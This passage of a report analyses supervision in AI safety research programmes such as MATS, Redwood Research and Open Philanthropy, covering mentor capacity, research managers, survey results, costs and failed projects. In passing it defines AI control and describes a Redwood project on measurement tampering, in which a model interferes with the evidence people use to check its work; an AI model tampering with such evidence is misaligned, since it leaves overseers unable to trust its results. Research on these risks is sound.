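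Xing and colleagues think large groups cause more mentees to drop out because mentees compete for the mentor's time. In large groups, mentees who stayed had written more papers with their mentor during training than those who dropped out, while in small groups there was no noticeable difference. Mentees were also more likely to drop out under mentors who published more. But mentors may choose to write with the students who already look most likely to succeed. A small group also doesn't guarantee more contact. A survey of graduate students summarised by preLights, a site where biologists discuss new preprints, found that very small labs and large labs both tended to have fewer meetings with the mentor.

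Selection is a problem here too. If the best mentors run large groups and attract the best students, that could explain why the survivors do so well, but it would make the low survival rate in those groups harder to explain. Xing and colleagues matched mentees on measures such as their early publications and their mentor's citations, and the lower survival remained. But matching can't correct for people missing from the data. A volunteer-run website is probably more likely to list a scientist who goes on to run a lab than one who left research, and it may list a little-known mentor's students only if they succeeded. Small groups would then look better than they were. The measure also counts someone who left a famous chemistry lab for a good industrial job as a dropout, whereas a MATS fellow who joins an AI company's safety team is a success for the programme.

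NERDS (2025), a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen and one of the groups behind the study, takes a practical lesson from it and describes itself as fairly large but with several mentors who are not too busy. If the problem in large groups is too little mentor attention, adding mentors should help more than splitting the group, because the juniors keep their colleagues.

### What sets the ceiling

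The most juniors a mentor can supervise depends on how often they get stuck, how much their projects have in common and how much the mentor has to read to judge the work. Garicano's formula covers the first of these. To include the others, suppose a mentor has A hours a week, each junior's questions take q hours, and each project takes m hours of meetings and r hours of reading. If juniors work in teams of k, the most the mentor can supervise is

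n = A / (q + (m + r)/k),

rounded down to whole teams. The table uses illustrative numbers. The mentor has eight hours a week, questions take 15 minutes per junior, and each project takes an hour of meetings and an hour of reading. The other rows change one number each.

| Case | Separate projects | Pairs | Teams of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 3 juniors | 6 | 8 |
| Questions take an hour per junior | 2 | 4 | 4 |
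| Reading takes three hours per project | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Better juniors alone would not let a senior supervise many more of them. If juniors never had a question, the mentor with separate projects could supervise four instead of three, because each project would still need a meeting and an hour's reading. Putting juniors in teams helps more, as long as each team's project is worth having several people on.

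Even when each junior has a separate project, the mentor has less to read if the projects are similar. A mentor who already knows the code and the earlier papers can tell quickly whether a result is surprising, and a solution to one fellow's problem may help another. If each project took half an hour of reading instead of an hour, the mentor in the example could supervise four separate projects. Streams that build on the mentor's own agenda have this advantage. GovAI's fellows come from many disciplines, and some take up subjects entirely new to them, so one supervisor could not easily do the reading for several of them. However, similar projects can all fail for the same reason, such as a shared method that doesn't work.

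How much a mentor has to read also depends on how well juniors report their work. One mentor works on AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to cause harm. This mentor spends the weekly hour going through the fellow's research log and asks for daily written updates, so problems come up before there is a long draft to check. In winter 2023–24 another mentor described one or two fellows as "hidden talents" who were held back from being great researchers by poor communication, among other things. Such a fellow takes more of the mentor's time than an equally able one who writes clearly.

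Mentors can also supervise more juniors by choosing people who need less help, though this takes more work beforehand. Nanda expects fellows to work independently and can supervise eight of them in six hours of meetings a week, but those six hours don't include the time spent on the online phase that selects them.

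## Research managers and the division of supervision

A mentor can also supervise more fellows, or the same number in less time, if someone else does part of the work. At MATS, research managers do that part. The senior time this saves depends on how much of the supervision needs a senior researcher's judgement.

### From optional coaching to weekly reports

MATS originally offered fellows optional coaching, called Scholar Support, on planning, productivity, careers and communication. MATS reports that 49 of 60 fellows used it in summer 2023, for an average of 3.4 hours each over the whole programme. The coaches took over some of what mentors usually do, such as helping fellows set goals, talk through ideas and settle disputes. But the coaches did not usually meet the mentors, and two fellows with the same mentor could have different coaches, so nobody was well placed to notice that both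 had the same problem.

That autumn, MATS's coordinator in London and Ethan Perez, a mentor who does experimental safety research, tried a different arrangement. Each of Perez's fellows had to meet a MATS staff member every week and answer four questions: how the project was going, what was delaying it, how much computing it used and needed, and whether they had any feedback for Perez. The staff member condensed the answers into a weekly report. Perez told MATS that these notes provided "almost all of the value of my 1:1 check-ins" with fellows, and that he wished they had started sooner. MATS then made research management the default for winter 2023–24, and 92% of the fellows who answered its final survey met a research manager at least once.

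### A week with a research manager

Cameron Holmes, a research manager in London in 2025, describes the weekly routine in *About my Job*. Each fellow took about half an hour of meetings and roughly another hour of follow-up, though the follow-up time varied. In the meeting, Holmes asked how the fellow was, discussed recent results, questioned the plan for the next experiments and agreed goals for the week. Holmes and the fellow also worked out what the fellow needed from the mentor. Afterwards, Holmes might comment on a draft, help with a job application or sort out a computing problem. Holmes also edited the meeting notes for the mentor, removing anything sensitive.

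Suppose a fellow tells her research manager on Monday that she has spent a week cleaning data and no longer knows whether the experiment is worth running. The manager suggests she raise this first at Wednesday's meeting with her mentor, and tells the mentor that she has doubts. The mentor can then spend the meeting deciding whether to continue. Otherwise, the fellow might have spent most of the meeting describing the data, and the mentor might have learned of her doubts two weeks later.

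Mentors in winter 2023–24 used the reports in much this way. One dealt with small problems and dissatisfactions at the next meeting, and thought they would otherwise have surfaced much later or not at all. Another switched from group to individual meetings because of feedback fellows had given the research manager. A third mainly learned from the reports how the fellow felt about the project's direction, and guessed that they would have settled on the same direction anyway, but more slowly.

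Fellows may tell a research manager things they would hide from a mentor, because the mentor's endorsement helps decide who gets an extension. MATS noticed that the mentor's role in extensions discouraged fellows from asking mentors for help. Every fellow has a research manager by default, so seeing one doesn't suggest that the fellow is struggling.

### What a mentor can hand over

| Part of supervision | What a research manager can do | What the mentor still has to do |
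|---|---|---|
| Planning | Turn the project into weekly goals and follow them up | Decide which question is worth answering |
| Experiments | Ask what each one would show and what might go wrong | Judge whether the result is right |
| Early warning | Notice that a fellow is stuck, confused or unhappy | Decide whether to change or drop the project |
| Conflicts | Help fellows settle disputes with one another | Settle disagreements about the research itself |
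| Writing and paperwork | Comment on drafts, help with the research plan and applications | Check the claims and decide whether to endorse the fellow |

The mentor keeps the parts of supervision that need research judgement. A research manager with that judgement would be a senior researcher, whose time is as scarce as the mentor's.

In practice, the roles of research manager and mentor overlap. Research managers at MATS sometimes describe their strengths by dividing 15 points among four skills, and Holmes gave six to managing people and four to supervising research. Some managers have become co-authors of fellows' papers. Holmes found that a manager can help without understanding the technical details, by asking about priorities, collaborators and uncertainties. But Holmes warns that a manager who gives a lot of support and too little criticism early on can steer a fellow towards uninformative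 experiments. A mentor then has to spend time correcting this.

The Existential Risk Alliance (ERA), which ran a fellowship in Cambridge in 2023, gave its research managers more of the work that comes before a placement. They hired the fellows, helped them refine their proposals and found mentors for them. They spent two to five hours per fellow clarifying what the research was meant to achieve, mostly before the fellowship began. In the ten-week break-even example, the mentor spent 20 hours on one-off tasks, and the placement would break even if the mentor handed over two of those hours. Delegating selection and scoping may therefore matter as much as delegating weekly meetings, although a mentor who takes no part in selection may get a fellow who needs more help.

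ERA's fellows rated their research managers highly, but most found it considerably more valuable to discuss the substance of their work with a mentor. Some thought the managers were too junior, though ERA doubted that more senior people would have wanted the job.

### What mentors and fellows said they gained

At the end of the winter 2023–24 round, MATS asked mentors and fellows how many extra productive hours they had gained from research management over the ten weeks, and how much more they had accomplished because of it. It also asked how large a grant they would have accepted in place of the meetings.

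| | Mentors | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| Extra productive hours, median | 4 | 10 |
| Extra productive hours, mean | 8.9 | 21 |
| Extra productive hours, total | 130 | about 1,200 |
| Extra work accomplished, median | 10% | 10% |
| Extra work accomplished, mean | 12% | 14% |
| Equivalent grant, median | $3,000 | $1,000 |
| Equivalent grant, mean | $5,900 | $1,711 |
| Equivalent grant, total | $88,000 | $95,810 |
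| Likelihood of recommending it, mean | 7.7 out of 10 | 7.9 out of 10 |

Dividing the totals by the means suggests that about 15 mentors and 56 fellows answered.

The median mentor gained only 24 minutes a week, and the average mentor 53. MATS argues that in a better-funded round, research managers would let each mentor take more fellows. Most mentors that winter had fewer fellows than they had asked for, so this went largely untested, but gains of this size would not make room for many more. In the earlier example of a mentor with eight hours a week and three fellows on separate projects, a fourth fellow would need a ninth hour, which is slightly more than even the average gain.

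Fellows gained far more hours than mentors, but each of their hours is worth less. In the break-even example, an hour of a junior's work was worth 0.12 senior hours, so the fellows' 1,200 hours would be worth 144 senior hours, compared with the 130 that mentors gained. On those assumptions, slightly more than half of the benefit came from making fellows more productive.

Mentors' answers to another question help explain why they saved so little time. All of them said they could have provided some of the research manager's support, but 57% said they probably would not have spent the time. Another 36% said they probably would have, and 7% said they almost certainly would have. These percentages fit 14 respondents, split eight, five and one. Research management replaced senior time only for the six who would have given it. It saved the other eight little time because it gave fellows support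 that they probably would not have received otherwise.

Fellows answered the same pair of questions, and only 7% thought their mentor would probably or certainly have given them better support. But the median fellow called mentorship a significant part of the programme's value and research management a small part.

The benefits also varied. One fellow credited a research manager with resolving major problems in a group, and another realised in conversations with a manager that they were almost constantly short of sleep. An experienced researcher working alone did not feel they needed a manager to stay on track.

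Mentors thought the time they spent with research managers was well used. They rated the support 7.3 on a scale where 5 meant the time was about as valuable as their alternative use of it, and 10 meant at least ten times as valuable. But 40% of mentors with a research manager, about six people, suggested that the manager could have more research experience. MATS planned to hire three or four more research managers for the next round and to make research experience a key factor in choosing them.

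Some questions still reached the mentor. When one fellow asked about the extension, the research manager could not answer, so the mentor had to contact the people in charge.

### Was it worth what it cost?

The stated values total about $184,000. Comparing that with the cost of staff requires some assumptions about managers' time. Holmes's account suggests 1.5 hours per fellow per week, and three hours is a reasonable upper figure for direct support. Daniel Filan, a senior research manager at MATS, has suggested that each manager has about six fellows, so a third estimate would count a full 40-hour manager week for every six fellows.

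In 2025, MATS advertised the job in London at £30 to £45 an hour, or roughly $40 to $60, with a midpoint of about $50. This is the pay figure closest in date to the survey. An October 2026 MATS advertisement, *Research Manager*, lists salaries that come to about $75 an hour in Berkeley. The table applies both rates to 56 fellows over ten weeks and leaves out payroll taxes, office space and training.

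| Staff time counted | Hours | Cost at $50 an hour | Cost at $75 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 hours per fellow per week | 840 | $42,000 | $63,000 |
| 3 hours per fellow per week | 1,680 | $84,000 | $126,000 |
| Full-time managers with six fellows each | 3,733 | $187,000 | $280,000 |

If the cost includes only direct support, the stated value is 1.5 to 4.4 times the cost in every case. If the programme has to pay for the managers' whole week, it roughly breaks even at the lower rate and loses money at the higher one. The full-time figure overstates the cost of research management, because managers also run events and improve the programme's systems. But a programme that hires full-time staff has to find enough useful work for the rest of their week.

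The research manager role is expensive if its only benefit is freeing senior time. At three hours per fellow and $50 an hour, each of the 130 hours that mentors gained cost about $650. MATS calculates that mentors who gained hours valued their time at an average of $690 an hour, so the role would just about be worthwhile even on that basis.

The corresponding figure for fellows is $160 an hour, but their total stated value divided by their total hours is about $80. MATS seems to have calculated a rate for each person and then averaged the rates, which gives a fellow who gained two hours as much weight as one who gained fifty. Both figures overstate the value of an hour, because the grant fellows named also covered things like emotional support. Some fellows reported no extra hours and still valued the meetings.

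### Why the reported hours are uncertain

To answer these questions, people had to imagine the same ten weeks without a research manager. MATS considers the questions about accomplishments and hours functionally similar, but fellows' answers to them don't match well. A 10% gain over ten 40-hour weeks would be 40 hours, while the median fellow reported gaining 10 hours. Both answers could be right if research managers mainly helped fellows use their time better, for example by dropping a pointless experiment. Fellows may also have chosen 10% because it is a natural number to give for a modest improvement.

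The previous summer's survey is another reason for doubt. Fellows then gave optional coaching the same average rating, 7.9, and reported gaining an average of 22 hours, against 21 with research management. The median value rose from $750 for coaching to $1,000 for research management, but the mean fell from $3,705 to $1,711. The two rounds differed in other ways, and the people who chose to see a coach may have been those who needed one most. Even so, fellows' answers give little evidence that research management helped them more than coaching did. Its main advantage was probably for mentors, whom the coaches had not usually met.

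In a later survey, fellows said on average that research management had helped them get 18% more done. Filan points out that with six fellows, this would make a research manager worth about one additional fellow. The manager would be worth 0.84 of a fellow at the winter 2023–24 average of 14%, and 0.6 at the median of 10%. Filan considers it "plausible but not obvious" that such numbers can be taken at face value. If they are even roughly right, a research manager could provide the same gain as additional fellows while using hardly any of the mentor time those fellows would need.

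Research management can also waste fellows' time, and the survey would miss this if fellows thought of reporting as part of the job. *What makes for good research managers, mentors, and leaders* (2026) describes a technical manager in London who asks researchers to write down their goals every morning and their results every evening, and to prepare slides for a weekly meeting. The team is unhappy about it. If the two messages took ten minutes each and the slides an hour, they would take each person two hours and 40 minutes a week, more than the one hour the median fellow at MATS gained.

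MATS could learn more by comparing fellows with and without a research manager. Some mentors in winter 2023–24 had no research manager, but they were not chosen at random, so their fellows may have differed in other ways. A fairer test would randomly assign some fellows more research management than others, then have reviewers assess their papers without knowing which fellows had received more.

### The job in 2025–26

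As MATS has grown, it has added another layer of management. According to *Senior Research Manager*, a MATS job advertisement from March 2026, a senior research manager starts with a team of three or four research managers and meets each of them weekly. The team supports between 20 and 64 fellows, depending on the needs of the fellows and their mentors. That is about seven fellows per manager if three managers share 20, and 16 if four share 64. Senior research managers also meet a director every week to discuss projects at risk.

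The extra layer takes time away from fellows. After becoming a senior research manager, Holmes supported half as many fellows and spent less than half the week on direct research management. Holmes spent the rest on supporting other managers, hiring, events and internal projects. Holmes also ran weekly sessions in which the London team discussed difficult cases without naming the people involved.

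Other programmes give each manager more people. *Research Manager, AI Governance*, an advertisement for a part-time London job in spring 2026, offered early-career applicants responsibility for 8 to 14 fellows. In *Why AI safety researchers should consider a contract* (2026), a researcher who had managed six groups in a programme called MARS discusses three-month contracts with five groups, each with a mentor and three or four mentees. At an hour and a half per mentee each week, the resulting 15 to 20 mentees would take 22.5 to 30 hours, so a manager could do the job only by doing little else or by meeting people in groups.

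Pay has risen at MATS. The hourly rates from 2025 come to about £62,000 to £94,000 for a full year. By that autumn, MATS's *Research Manager (Berkeley, London)* listed £85,000 to £130,000 for London, over a third more, and the range was the same in October 2026. The current range in Berkeley is $130,000 to $180,000, with up to $200,000 for senior managers. Pivotal Research, which runs fellowships in London, offered the equivalent of £42,000 a year for its winter 2025 round. Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative's *Research Manager, AI Safety* lists $100,000 to $145,000 for a job that is 70% research management. Center for AI Safety's *Research Manager* lists the highest range, $170,000 to $260,000. The pay differs so much that these are probably not all the same job, despite the shared title.

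The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), which works to prevent suffering on a vast scale, has gone furthest in separating support from direction. Its research affiliates have no line manager. In 2026, CLR advertised in *Open Position* for a research manager, paid £44 an hour, to be their main source of regular support. The manager would meet each affiliate roughly weekly, comment on drafts, help with planning and, if asked, criticise the quality of their work. The affiliates would still choose their own directions, and the manager would not be responsible for their performance. CLR would not ask the manager to tell its managing director anything the manager would not also tell the affiliate.

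CLR expects each affiliate to need two to three hours of the manager's time a week. With four affiliates, the job would take 11 to 17 hours a week, including events, the manager's own training and meetings with the managing director. This arrangement uses very little senior time, but it suits people who can already choose their own direction. CLR does not require the manager to be a senior researcher, so a fellow who still needs to be told when her question is a bad one would not reliably get that from the manager.

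### Are good research managers scarce too?

If research managers were as hard to find as mentors, hiring them would replace one shortage with another. The careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours calls research management a substantial bottleneck in *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026). It explains that the work requires some familiarity with safety research as well as management experience and social skill, and people who care about AI safety generally want to do research themselves.

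Much of the published evidence for a shortage of research managers comes from Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS. The 80,000 Hours article reports a conversation with him, though it adds that other leaders have said similar things. The researcher who recommends three-month contracts also cites Kidd for the shortage, and *What makes for good research managers, mentors, and leaders* cites 80,000 Hours. The 23 interviews MATS held in late 2025 provide some broader support, since they found growing demand for "amplifiers", people who raise the output of others. That category also includes people who manage projects across organisations or turn technical work into policy, so the finding isn't specifically about research managers.

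In The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a podcast interview from January 2026, Kidd said that amplifiers were most in demand at organisations with about 10 to 30 staff, because few people are both excellent managers and experienced researchers. They were not yet the most wanted type across the whole field, but Kidd expected them to be within a year or two as AI took over more technical work. Kidd says Google gets round the shortage by having one person direct the research and another manage the people, so that neither needs both sets of skills, and that MATS tries to do the same.

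The rise in pay at MATS is consistent with a shortage, but MATS may also have wanted more experienced people or changed the terms of the job. Vacancies show only that programmes are hiring. Figures on how long posts stay empty, or how many good applicants each attracts, would be better evidence.

Programmes should find it easier to train or recruit research managers than to produce senior researchers, even if research managers are scarce now. 80,000 Hours suggests that project managers, people managers and executive coaches can all do the job well, and MATS accepts two to five years' experience in any mix of management, research, policy and mentoring. If each research manager took six fellows, the roughly 120 fellows announced for summer 2026 would need 20 research managers, compared with about 100 mentors.

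Some mentors' preference for research managers with more research experience complicates this. If the best research managers are people who have done safety research, programmes will have to recruit people who could otherwise be doing that research. The researcher who recommends contracts admits that managers make no progress on their own research agenda, may lose momentum on existing projects and can find the work emotionally taxing. But the advice is for people who have done some research and not yet found a full-time job. The field probably loses much less by giving up three months of such a person's research time than three months of a mentor's, and managing five groups lets the manager see how five mentors choose projects and deal with failure.

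## Cases where supervision cost more than it returned

Few organisations have described supervision that was not worth the time it took. The most useful accounts come from Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety organisation founded in 2021, from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and from MATS. None published the senior hours involved, so the break-even formula can't be used to tell whether a case was a loss. In some cases the people in charge said they had made a mistake. In others the loss is inferred, because they regretted only part of what happened or because the complaint came from outsiders.

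### Hiring faster than Redwood could manage

Redwood had six or seven staff in mid-2021, when it began a project to train a language model never to describe anyone getting hurt. Its leaders planned to double the technical staff every six months, reaching about a hundred people after two years. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, Shlegeris and Greenblatt recall that the leaders chose this pace because money and talented applicants both seemed plentiful, and because they expected to learn how to manage a large safety research group sooner than others had. Within a year Redwood had about 20 people, counting interns. By the time it wrote its first paper on AI control, in 2023, it was down to four full-time staff.

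Redwood's leaders acknowledged a loss more clearly than those in any other case here. Buck Shlegeris, who now leads Redwood, calls the plan "ambitious and foolish" in hindsight. Nate Thomas, its chief executive at the time, wrote in 2023 that Redwood's most important error so far was trying to grow too quickly. He thought it had put stress on inexperienced managers and given some staff an unexpectedly bad time. Two people at Open Philanthropy, Redwood's main funder, had warned him about this more than once, but he had worried that waiting for a very clear plan would slow Redwood's learning and deny people a chance to contribute.

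Doubling every six months is growth of 300% a year, ten times the rate that Vyssotsky thought a large software project could absorb. But some of the later shrinkage had little to do with supervision. Interns' terms ended, the first project went badly, and several people left because they wanted to work on interpretability, in which the leaders had lost confidence.

A project on measurement tampering, in which a model interferes with the evidence people use to check its work, is a better example of juniors arriving too early. Ryan Greenblatt, who led much of it, says that several people joined while the main obstacle was still confusion about the basic ideas. They were not very productive, and both they and the leaders became less keen on their staying. It is much harder for a senior researcher to delegate deciding which experiment makes sense than to delegate the experiment itself.

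Shlegeris concludes that Redwood should have decided what it wanted to do, and what kind of people it needed, before hiring many of them. He also thinks a larger staff would have worked "wildly better" if either Ethan Perez or Rohin Shah, both experienced researchers, had said yes when Redwood approached them. Greenblatt is less sure, because Perez knew less about running experiments in 2022 than he does now.

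### REMIX and the attempt to economise on review

In the winter of 2022–23 Redwood ran REMIX, a month-long programme in which participants tried to explain how language models produce particular behaviours. In *Apply to the Redwood Research Mechanistic Interpretability Experiment (REMIX)*, Nadeau, Xander123 and colleagues (2022) presented it as a way for a larger group to apply Redwood's methods in parallel. Participants would train for a week and then, by default, do research directed by Redwood's staff.

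Shlegeris had considered taking on 50 interns for such work earlier that year but decided against it, partly because Redwood had no good way to check the quality of their work. By the autumn Redwood had developed causal scrubbing, an algorithm that turns a proposed explanation of a model's behaviour into a large set of tests. It could reject an explanation but not confirm one, though Redwood still expected it to make reviewing participants' work much more efficient. REMIX was therefore partly a bet that software could reduce the supervision each junior needed enough for a small staff to supervise dozens of them.

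In *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* (2023), an anonymous group that included two safety researchers wrote that Redwood's REMIX program had brought in 30 to 50 juniors, and that many of their projects had failed, predictably and avoidably, because they lacked research mentorship. Redwood then had about ten researchers, including people on trial, few of them senior. Even if all ten had supervised, each would have had three to five participants. The critics based their account on conversations and did not say how many projects failed.

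Redwood's leaders describe a different problem, their own doubts about interpretability research. In late 2022 they used causal scrubbing to score explanations that researchers had already proposed, and most of the scores were disappointing. Shlegeris and Greenblatt say they were already much more pessimistic about interpretability before REMIX began. During a week's holiday in the middle of the programme, Shlegeris wondered whether the subject deserved so much of Redwood's effort. He now thinks Redwood should not have worked on interpretability at all in that period.

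That regret is about the research topic rather than REMIX, and neither of them says that supervising the participants took more time than it was worth. The claim that REMIX was a loss therefore rests on the critics and on inference. Redwood also had other aims, including finding people to hire and learning how to run a large joint project. In the announcement, Shlegeris guessed that the research would be worth the money and probably the organisers' time, but he admitted that there were strong reasons for doubt and that the decision depended partly on these other benefits. Participants may have gained too. One wrote afterwards that they had learned life can be "an order of magnitude better", though this is not evidence of the research's value.

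More mentors would probably have saved some projects. They would not have helped Redwood much if its leaders were about to abandon the subject, although participants could have used the training elsewhere. The leaders would have saved more time by settling their doubts before the programme started. Redwood planned for a few participants to arrive early and try out the teaching materials, but that could only show whether the course worked. Two or three people could have spent the month on the research first to find out whether it was worth doing.

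### Open Philanthropy's twelve trial analysts

Open Philanthropy, which funds AI safety among other causes, had a similar difficulty with work that it had not yet defined. In *Reflections on Our 2018 Generalist Research Analyst Recruiting*, Muehlhauser (2019) describes a three-month trial that 12 people began in September 2018. Nearly all did one large project on the likely impact of its farm animal welfare grants, and at least one other project suited to their own interests. Open Philanthropy hired four of them, and a fifth applicant without a trial.

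Open Philanthropy's staff usually could not tell who would suit the job until about two months into the trial. Much of the work was new to the organisation, so it had no finished examples to show people, and how it would judge them was unclear. The trial was also more stressful than the organisers had realised. Muehlhauser thought that even with improvements, judging most people would take four to six weeks.

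The trial cost 36 months of salary for twelve people over three months, plus three months' severance for each person who received no offer. If none of the eight people who weren't hired received an offer, the total was 60 months of pay, or 15 for each of the four hires. Muehlhauser gives no figure for staff time. If each analyst needed three hours of senior staff time a week, as in the break-even example, supervision would have taken about 470 hours over 13 weeks, or nearly 120 per hire. That excludes the time spent designing the tests and choosing the twelve.

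Open Philanthropy did not call the trial a loss. It was very excited about the people it hired, and their work in later years may have been worth many times the staff time spent on the trial. It also offered to introduce some of the strongest unsuccessful applicants to other employers. But Muehlhauser wrote that it would probably not run so large a trial again soon, and would instead try out far fewer people at a time, with work chosen for each of them.

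Better guides and examples would also have helped, but he expected that writing them could take years, as could designing better entrance tests. Open Philanthropy had borrowed some tests from the charity evaluator GiveWell, which had refined them over several years. These seemed fair and reliable but were less relevant to the job. A new test was closer to the real work but may have favoured people who already knew certain ideas. A good test can save a lot of supervision if the employer trusts the result, as it did with the applicant who was hired without a trial.

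### A follow-up that took four times as long

Redwood's first control paper took about four months, with an average of two or three people working on it. Its follow-up, Ctrl-Z, tested similar methods on AI agents that act over many steps, and took 16 or 17 months. Redwood's staff did some of the work, and MATS fellows and others joined for parts of it. For some of that time, only Aryan Bhatt was working on it full time.

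Greenblatt thinks that people coming and going made the project much slower. Shlegeris adds that attention was divided and many of those involved were not very experienced. He also blames himself for building a poor first version of the experimental setting. It caused the researchers all kinds of problems, but Redwood did not prioritize improving it until later. In this case, a senior researcher's mistake wasted work that was partly done by juniors.

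The comparison exaggerates the cost of turnover. The first paper could use an existing set of coding problems that happened to suit its experiments, whereas Ctrl-Z needed a realistic setting for agents, which was hard to build. Shlegeris is also fairly happy with the results of Ctrl-Z and has no "massive regrets", and many of the people who learned on it now do productive control research at Redwood. The project would have looked like a loss if its senior hours had been compared with its output after a year, but it may well have been a gain when the later work of the people it trained is included.

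Greenblatt advises that a very small group build the first version, give it most of their time and take full responsibility for it. Fellows who arrive later then have something stable to work on. A fellow who arrives for ten weeks while the setting is still changing may leave before producing anything usable, and the next fellow has to learn it all again.

### Fellows who were a poor fit

In the summer 2023 round of MATS, 15 mentors supervised 60 fellows. Writing for MATS, Rocket and colleagues expected that some of these fellows would never do research valuable enough to justify mentoring them, and thought that a better application process could have identified them. They made this forecast soon after the round and did not say how many fellows they meant.

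The mentors' ratings suggest that few fellows' work was worth less than the time spent supervising it. Mentors rated how strongly they supported each fellow's research continuing, and 94% of fellows received at least 7 out of 10. At that rate, three or four of the 60 fellows would have scored lower. However, not every mentor answered, and a mentor could want a fellow to continue while doubting that the summer had been worth the time.

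Rocket and colleagues proposed stricter selection, which would let some mentors give each remaining fellow more attention. In the next round, better information about applicants was not always enough to improve selection. MATS had paid for programming tests, but one mentor rejected two applicants with perfect or nearly perfect scores. That mentor later wished their applicants had had more programming experience.

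Even a capable fellow can be wrong for a particular mentor. One fellow that winter had two mentors. The first wanted someone who would write code without asking about its broader purpose, which the fellow realised too late. The second was easier to get on with but left the direction so open that the fellow worked mostly alone. Mentors had already described their working styles for applicants, but this didn't prevent the mismatch. A short trial task, or a blunt conversation in the first week about who would decide what, might have revealed it while the fellow could still change streams.

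### Too little supervision

Cutting supervision can also waste senior time. In the ten-week break-even example, a mentor who gave three hours a week lost two hours overall. A mentor who gave one hour a week would lose ten hours, because only a quarter of the junior's work would be usable and the mentor would still have spent 20 hours selecting the junior and scoping the project.

Some MATS fellows in winter 2023–24 described limited supervision from their mentors. One, who worked remotely, met their mentor only once a week for 20 to 30 minutes in the last two or three weeks, and mostly used the time to report progress. The mentor offered encouragement and introductions but almost no help with writing, so the fellow did most of the project alone or with help from others. Another fellow, who thought their mentor was "probably not involved enough", eventually got enough guidance from a peer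 and a research manager, who took on part of the supervision.

A third fellow called the mentor's time extremely valuable and wished there had been more of it. In Rocket and colleagues' survey of the previous summer's round, 55% of the fellows who answered thought their mentor would probably or definitely not have given them extra time if asked. One fellow credited the mentor with only a fifth of the programme's value because the mentor had mostly listened and not intervened, though the mentor had also reviewed the paper and arranged an outside review.

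None of these fellows said the placement was a waste, and a hands-off mentor suits some people. Their accounts show that supervision was sometimes thin, but not whether the research suffered. For the remote fellow, the obvious remedy would have been to send the progress report beforehand and use the half-hour for decisions.

The effect on research is easier to see in the project that Redwood began in 2021. Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who advised Redwood part time, said the team spent a few weeks of the follow-up work stuck on what was essentially a standard problem in the field. The team dropped that line of work after several months, and he thought one or two would have been enough. An experienced researcher regularly reviewing the experiments might have recognised the problem in an afternoon.

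*Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, published anonymously, similarly blamed Redwood's shortage of senior machine-learning researchers, and argued that a more thorough reading of earlier work could have saved considerable time and money. Steinhardt partly disagreed. He thought Redwood had chosen a good problem, and pointed out that people can always call an ambitious project's failure obvious afterwards. The project had also produced a paper at a leading conference. In his view, Redwood needed to discover sooner that its approach wasn't working, which is one purpose of senior review.

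### Why so few failures are on record

A failed project usually leaves nothing to publish. According to the critics, a significant part of Redwood's research never appeared outside the organisation, and Shlegeris says the same of most of Greenblatt's interpretability work. If a fellow's experiments fail and the mentor moves on, the project may leave no public record.

People also have reasons to keep quiet. The critics of Redwood wanted to sign their names but thought it would be professionally unwise. Fellows may need a reference from the mentor they would be complaining about, and a mentor who says publicly that a fellow wasted their time could damage the fellow's career at its start. Each mentor has only a few fellows, so even an anonymous complaint may be easy to trace.

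Surveys at the end of a programme can miss failures because the people who had the worst time may not answer. At least 56 of the 63 fellows in MATS's winter 2023–24 round filled in the final survey, so this was not a large problem there. Mentors assessed 56 fellows and gave them an average of 8.1 out of 10 for how strongly they should receive support to continue. If the other seven had all scored 3, one placement in nine would have gone badly, but the average would have fallen only to about 7.5.

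A programme can also discount a mentor's low rating when reporting it. One mentor that winter rated their likelihood of recommending MATS at 2 out of 10. MATS said it suspected the score was artificially low because of circumstances unrelated to the programme's quality. That may be true, but nobody outside MATS can tell, and this mentor's account would have been the most useful here.

Organisations that publish their mistakes are unlikely to be typical. Redwood's leaders could talk frankly about 2022 because their later work had gone well, and Open Philanthropy was pleased with the analysts it had hired. A group that closed after its senior staff spent two years supervising juniors who produced little would have less reason to write about it, and might have no staff left to do so.

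Programmes could fill much of this gap with a short survey. Six months after each placement, including those that ended early, they could ask the mentor roughly how many hours supervision took and whether the mentor would accept the same fellow again. If programmes published only the totals, no mentor would have to criticise anyone by name.

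## Whether senior time, money or posts set the limit

Placements that waste senior time do the most damage if senior time is the field's scarcest resource, as the strong version of the argument holds. If it is, mentors would have as many fellows as they could handle, and money would go unspent because nobody could supervise the people it might pay for. A programme could raise its output by adding a mentor but not by adding funding.

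For a single fellowship round, the number of places is the smallest of

B/c, M × k and A,

where B is the programme's budget, c the cost of a fellow, M the number of mentors, k the number of fellows each mentor will take and A the number of applicants good enough to admit. If a programme can pay for 60 fellows and its 20 mentors would take four each, another mentor creates no new places, though the 60 fellows might get more attention.

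### Mentors who wanted more fellows

In winter 2023–24, money was the smallest limit of the three. MATS could not give most of its mentors as many fellows as they asked for. Nearly all of them said that another fellow would take time from their own projects, but most were willing to give up that time. Only 20%, about four people, said another fellow would take time from the fellows they already had.

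MATS had also cut the stipend from $40 to $30 an hour after the previous round. It estimates that this made room for about 18 more fellows, for a total of 63 instead of about 45. The cut created those places without adding any mentors, so mentor time could not have been the limit.

However, mentor time may have been close to becoming the limit. Some mentors got as many fellows as they wanted, and two took more than the maximum they had set. MATS expected many more mentors to reach their maximum in a better-funded round. It did not publish the total number of fellows its mentors would have taken, so we can't tell how much more money it could have used before running out of supervision.

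MATS explained that its funding also depended partly on funders' enthusiasm for the mentors in a given round. Adding a mentor whom funders admire may therefore create places for fellows even when money is the limit, because that mentor can bring in funding. An equally able mentor unknown to funders would not have this effect.

### Would-be mentors turned away

Many more people now apply to mentor at MATS than it accepts. Ryan Kidd, its co-director, gave several of the figures below in the comments on *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), his post calling for more people to start organisations. MATS's *Naci Cankaya*, a profile of a former fellow, adds that 115 people applied to mentor in summer 2025, when 57 people mentored. The figure for summer 2026 is the share of applicants who received an offer.

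| Round | Fellow applicants accepted | Mentor applicants accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | 33% | 100% |
| Winter 2023–24 | 15% | |
| Summer 2025 | 4.3% | about 50% |
| Winter 2026 | | 27% |
| Summer 2026 | 5.7% | |

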